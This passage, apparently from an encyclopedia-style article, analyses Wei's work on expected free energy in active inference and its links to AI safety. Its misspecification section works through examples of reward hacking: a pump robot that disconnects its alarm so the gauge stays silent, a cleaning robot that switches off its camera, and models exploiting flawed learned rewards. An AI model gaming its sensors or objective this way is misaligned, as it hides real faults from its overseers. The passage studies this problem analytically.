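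Laouar and colleagues got a less favourable result for a different information bonus. They compared their planner, which ignores observations when these have little value, with three others on three benchmarks. These were tracking a target, a RockSample variant with many more observations, and laser tag with about 1.5 million possible observations. Over 1,000 trials at each of several computing budgets, their planner earned the most reward on all three. The worst planner was a version of POMCP with a bonus for the entropy of observations, meaning how unpredictable they are. Even a purely open-loop planner beat this version on two of the benchmarks, because ignoring observations saved enough computation to look further ahead.

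An entropy bonus is cruder than EFE's bonus because it rewards observations that are merely random. A broken gauge that shows alarm or silence at random has maximum entropy but gives no information, so EFE would assign it no bonus. Laouar and colleagues suggest that the losing planner sought out observations irrelevant to the reward, a weakness EFE also has.

### Information that may be useful later

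Knowing how the coin landed is worthless only because the agent's goal is fixed. It would be useful if the next prize depended on the coin. Kandemir and Çelikok prove a version of this for agents that learn how their world behaves. They compare active inference, with the square-root correction, to Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning algorithm that explores according to how uncertain it is about the value of its actions. With a fixed reward, the corrected bonus has no advantage. But if an adversary sets a new goal for each attempt after studying the agent's data, Bayes-UCBVI can stop trying actions that the new goal requires, and its total regret then grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. The corrected agent's regret grows only with the square root of that number, because its bonus doesn't depend on its current goal.

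This advantage requires the agent to be curious about the right thing. Kandemir and Çelikok also describe an agent that is uncertain which observations each state produces and gets credit for finding out. It prefers a worse action because that action keeps yielding new observations. If there are enough new observations to last the whole task, the agent's losses grow in proportion to the number of attempts.

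*Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) gives a condition under which a learning agent has enough curiosity to limit its losses. The agent scores each option by multiplying the expected information gain by an adjustable weight, which corresponds to 1/λ, and subtracting the expected loss. The condition is that at every step at least one option scores zero or more. Since the agent picks the highest-scoring option, its expected loss at each step is then at most the weight times the expected information gain. Over all steps, the total expected loss is at most the highest weight used times the total information gain. A higher weight makes the condition easier to meet but also raises this limit. Too little curiosity is therefore a problem as well as too much, whereas Wei's warning about distraction concerns only too much.

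### Reception

Wei's presentation at the NeurIPS workshop was a spotlight talk. In a paper accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, Laouar and colleagues cite Wei's definition of the value of information and call it a "static dichotomy". They don't discuss active inference, so their criticism doesn't address his claim about EFE.

Other researchers have studied related questions without drawing on the paper. Cooper and Velasquez also connect EFE to planning over beliefs, but they don't mention the paper in their review of earlier research. Champion and colleagues don't cite it either, though Wei cites one of their preprints. In October 2026, Kandemir and Çelikok wrote that no earlier study had guaranteed that regret in active inference grows more slowly than the number of attempts. Wei's theorem doesn't contradict this, because his agent has nothing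 to learn from one attempt to the next.

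## Preferences in place of rewards, and what happens when goals are misstated

Wei uses "reward specification" in a narrow sense, for the problem of how strong an agent's preferences should be relative to its interest in information. He doesn't discuss AI safety in the paper, or what happens when a designer gives an agent the wrong goal. In an undated comment on the forum LessWrong, under the name Ran W, he wrote that he was still thinking about how active inference's view of reward bears on safety and alignment. This section therefore bases the connection to safety on what his results imply and on other people's arguments.

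Reward misspecification means giving an agent an objective that differs from what its designer wants. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded when its sensors register no mess. The robot can get the reward by cleaning, but also by avoiding messy rooms or switching off its camera.

### Converting rewards into preferences

The two-door example used Wei's rule for turning a reward R(o) into a preference distribution. In full, the rule is:

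P̃(o) = exp(λR(o)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(λR(o)) over all observations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms reverses the conversion:

log P̃(o) = λR(o) − log Z

Suppose a silent gauge has a reward of 1, an alarm has a reward of 0, and λ is 1. Silence then has a probability of 0.731 and the alarm 0.269. Their logarithms are −0.313 and −1.313, which differ by 1, just as the rewards do. The constant log Z doesn't affect comparisons between plans of equal length. It can matter if some plans end sooner, because log-probabilities are never positive and a longer plan adds up more of them.

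A mistake in the reward therefore becomes the same mistake in the preferences. The pump robot already has such a mistake built in, because it prefers a silent gauge and its designer presumably wants a working pump. Suppose the robot can disconnect the alarm. (This example and the other numerical ones in this section use Wei's definitions but are not his.) With P̃(silent) at 0.9 and even odds of a blockage, the options compare as follows:

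| Action | Pragmatic value | Information gain | EFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| disconnect the alarm | −0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| replace the pump, then read | −0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| read the gauge | −1.20 | 0.19 | 1.01 |

Disconnecting the alarm beats replacing the pump whenever P̃(silent) is above 0.5, because the gauge gives a false alarm one time in five even with a new pump. The information bonus doesn't fix this, because although it leads the robot to read the gauge instead of disconnecting the alarm when P̃(silent) is below about 0.595, the robot then leaves the pump as it is.

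A reward on the hidden state would avoid this problem. If the robot got 1 for a working pump and 0 for a blocked one, it would expect 0.5 after disconnecting the alarm and 1 after replacing the pump. Preferences about observations can't express that goal, since a disconnected alarm is silent in both states. Some versions of EFE put the preferences on states, which works as long as the agent's model is right. But an agent that learns from a reward signal still depends on the sensor that produces it, as Kiefer's robot does.

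### Scale becomes part of the goal

Doubling every reward doesn't change what a reward-maximiser does, but it makes an EFE agent less inclined to seek information, just as doubling λ would. A designer can therefore rank every outcome correctly and still get the wrong behaviour. Wei's Assumption 5.3, which requires strong enough preferences, is partly a condition on the scale of the rewards.

When preferences are written as probabilities, it is hard to judge the size of the rewards they imply. Raising P̃(silent) from 0.9 to 0.99 more than doubles the difference in reward between silence and an alarm, from 2.20 to 4.60. Even a very low probability may not rule out an outcome. Suppose a designer gives a disaster a preference probability of one in a million, intending to rule it out. The natural logarithm of a millionth is −13.8, so a 1% risk of the disaster lowers pragmatic value by only 0.14.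 Learning how a fair coin landed adds 0.69, so the agent would accept the risk to find out. A probability of zero causes a different problem. Its logarithm is minus infinity, so any action with the slightest chance of disaster gets the worst possible score. If every action carries some chance of disaster, they all get the same score and the agent can't rank them by risk.

### Matching a distribution

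Wei also rearranges EFE into a form that makes the agent's goal look quite different:

−EFE = − KL( P(o) ‖ P̃(o) ) − E[ H( P(o | s) ) ]

The first term, risk, measures how far the agent's predicted distribution of observations, P(o), is from its preferred one. The second, ambiguity, is the average entropy of the observations in each state, or how unpredictable they are even when the state is known. If the agent can see the state directly, there is no ambiguity. The agent then scores best through distribution matching, where outcomes occur with the frequencies in the preference distribution.

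Suppose the preference distribution gives one outcome probability 0.7 and another 0.3. The agent can have the first outcome for certain, or enter a lottery with a 70% chance of the first and 30% of the second. The table uses the logarithms of 0.7 and 0.3 as rewards and adds entropy divided by λ.

| Option | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
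| first outcome for certain | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 | −0.357 |
| 70/30 lottery | −0.611 | 0.611 | 0 | −0.407 |

A reward-maximiser takes the certain outcome, while the matcher takes the lottery if λ is below about 2.4. The lottery's entropy is also the information the matcher gains by seeing the result, so the lottery appeals to it for the same reason as the unrelated coin in the previous section. But the matcher doesn't vary its own choices. If it can have either outcome for certain, it picks the first every time, because Wei's formula scores each action separately.

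In the choice above, matching lowers the overall chance of harm only if the designer's ranking is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose one of the two outcomes is harmful. If the ranking is backwards, so that the harmful outcome is the one with 0.7, the reward-maximiser causes harm every time and the matcher 70% of the time. If the ranking is right, the maximiser never causes harm and the matcher does so 30% of the time. If e is the probability that the ranking is wrong, the chance of harm is e for the maximiser and 0.3 + 0.4e for the matcher, which is lower only if e is above 0.5. Matching spreads the harm across both cases, which could still be useful where repeated harm is much worse than occasional harm, for instance if a patient can survive a few wrong doses but not a hundred in a row.

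Kiefer mentions another possible advantage of preferences in a footnote. A well-known thought experiment imagines an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it gets a reward for each one. Kiefer suggests that a "paperclip stabilizer", which keeps the number near a target, is perhaps less threatening. Preference distributions do rule out the most extreme maximiser, because a reward of 1 per paperclip, without limit, would require exponentials that add up to infinity. But if the agent's paperclip counter stops at a million, the reward can be converted, and with λ at 1 the resulting distribution gives the full million a probability of 63%. A reward function can also have a target, so the protection comes from choosing a sensible target, whether it is written as a reward or a preference.

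### What behaviour reveals about preferences

Preferences are easy to misstate by hand, so a designer might try to infer them from behaviour. This is difficult partly because of the complete class theorem, which goes back to Abraham Wald in 1947. As Wei reads it, for any reward function and any choices, some prior beliefs make those choices Bayes-optimal. He writes in his conclusion that one could have anticipated his result from this theorem.

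That is too broad, because no beliefs can justify giving up £10 for nothing if doing so leaves the agent worse off in every state. In its usual form, the theorem applies to admissible decision rules, meaning those for which no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. The theorem also doesn't help anyone find a suitable λ, because it relies on being free to choose the agent's beliefs, whereas all the planners in Wei's comparison start with the same correct ones.

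Still, the theorem implies that choices alone don't reveal a goal. Suppose the pump robot sees an alarm and leaves the pump alone. It may have started with a 15% probability of a blockage, which the alarm raised to only 41%, too low to justify replacement under the original rewards of 10 and −10. Or it may have concluded that a blockage was 80% likely, but have a reward of −50 for replacing a working pump, so that the expected reward of replacement was −2. An observer can't distinguish these explanations without knowing something about the robot's beliefs or its rewards.

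### Taking the target from people

This problem came up in the comments on Steven Byrnes's LessWrong post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. Byrnes, who is mainly interested in the safety of artificial general intelligence, had found no claim about the brain that was easier to discuss in terms of free energy. A commenter named Jeff Beck defended the principle at length, and his side of the exchange is listed in LessWrong's *All of Jeff Beck's Comments + Replies*. He is probably the computational neuroscientist of that name whose research includes active inference and who was the guest on the MLST podcast episode *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2023).

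Beck objected that when a reinforcement learning model fails to predict someone's behaviour, one can't tell whether the model has the wrong beliefs or the wrong reward without further assumptions. A common method for inferring rewards assumes that people reason like perfect Bayesians, which he did not find credible. He preferred to define an agent by how often its actions and observations occur.

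Beck thought this could also make AI safer. An AI told to end world hunger might maximise its reward by killing everyone. He proposed observing how people make decisions in some area and recording how often each action and outcome occurs. These frequencies give the designer a target that is acceptable though perhaps not optimal. The designer then trains an agent to match the target using the free energy of the expected future, which Millidge and colleagues had proposed as a replacement for EFE. To improve on people, the designer trains a second agent towards better outcomes while holding the frequencies of its actions fixed, so that it does nothing drastic. Beck acknowledged that some outcomes may be out of reach under that constraint, and suggested changing the target in small steps.

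Byrnes liked the aim but doubted that anyone could obtain the target. Many human actions are invisible, such as deciding what to think about or recalling a memory. Even when a movement is visible, it can be hard to tell whether it was deliberate or caused by a jostle or a gust of wind. And the outcomes that matter most for advanced AI are missing from the data. If the AI invents a new gadget, there is no data on how people behave with it.

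Holding action frequencies fixed also protects less than it seems to, because an agent could make as many bank transfers as a person does but send them all to the wrong accounts.

When Byrnes asked whether the two approaches were different, Beck replied that they are "more or less equivalent in terms of expressive power". A suitable reward function and inference method turn one kind of agent into the other. If so, any gain in safety comes from using human data and penalising unusual actions, and reinforcement learning can do both. Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly penalise KL divergence from the original model. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* points out that this training can be seen as extracting a particular conditioned distribution from the original model. With a penalty weight of β, the best policy multiplies the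 original probability of each response by exp(R/β), where R is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one.

The penalty reduces the effect of a wrong reward. Suppose β is 1 and the original model gives a harmful response one time in a thousand. If that response mistakenly has a reward of 5 and all others have 0, the trained model gives it 13% of the time, whereas a model trained only to maximise reward would always give it. With a mistaken reward of 10, the figure is 96%. The penalty keeps the model closer to what it learned from human text, while the entropy term in distribution matching favours variety of any kind.

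Wei discusses Byrnes's worry over new situations in a different context. In *Why do we need RLHF* (2024), posted on the Alignment Forum, he asks why developers train language models on human feedback instead of just having them imitate good examples. One reason is exposure bias. An imitator learns what to do only in situations its examples cover, so one mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. With an error of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the total is on the order of 10, compared with 0.1 if the learner gets corrections on situations it has brought about itself. A learned reward can provide such corrections.

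The other reason is to outperform the examples, which requires an accurate reward. Wei considers that highly unlikely, because models are known to exploit errors in learned rewards. He suspects that much of the benefit of human feedback comes from reducing exposure bias. If so, Beck's first agent, which only copies people, would give up less than it appears to, though it would still need a way to handle unfamiliar situations.

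### Doing without a stated goal

Kiefer doubts that a better objective can solve the problem. He argues that an agent whose program fixes its objective has no reason not to "hack" it. He allows that objectives like those of active inference, which keep an agent's variables near target values, may be slightly harder to exploit when the agent computes them in many places at once, but he calls this a digression. He also jokes in a footnote that "active inference" is the polite name for a predictor taking control of its surroundings so that it receives only inputs it can easily predict.

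His own proposal is to build agents whose reasoning can't be separated from the physical fluctuations of their hardware, as he believes is the case in living things. He thinks only such agents could truly value anything, and he concedes that they might be self-interested. The pump example supports his claim that changing the form of an objective doesn't prevent hacking, but it is less clear why an agent with its own values would share its designer's.

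Another approach is to help people without working out what they want. The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) maximises a person's empowerment, which is how much their actions influence later states. It might clear obstacles from someone's path without knowing where they are going. Myers, Tuyls and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to language models. They argue that training on an inferred reward often encourages an assistant to finish tasks by itself when it should leave important decisions to the person. Kiefer points out that one can view a version of the active inference objective as empowerment plus a constraint on preferred states, although in that version the agent increases its own influence rather than a person's.

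Wei examined the 2024 method on his blog, ran-weii, in April 2025. He liked that the designer needn't specify a reward, but argued that the assistant must still implicitly learn a model of the person. He also questioned the proof that more empowerment guarantees the person more reward. One step multiplies an upper limit by a number no larger than 1, which could bring the limit below the quantity it should cap. The designer must still decide which kinds of influence count, since an assistant that gives someone control over a hundred light switches may score higher than one that opens the only door they need.
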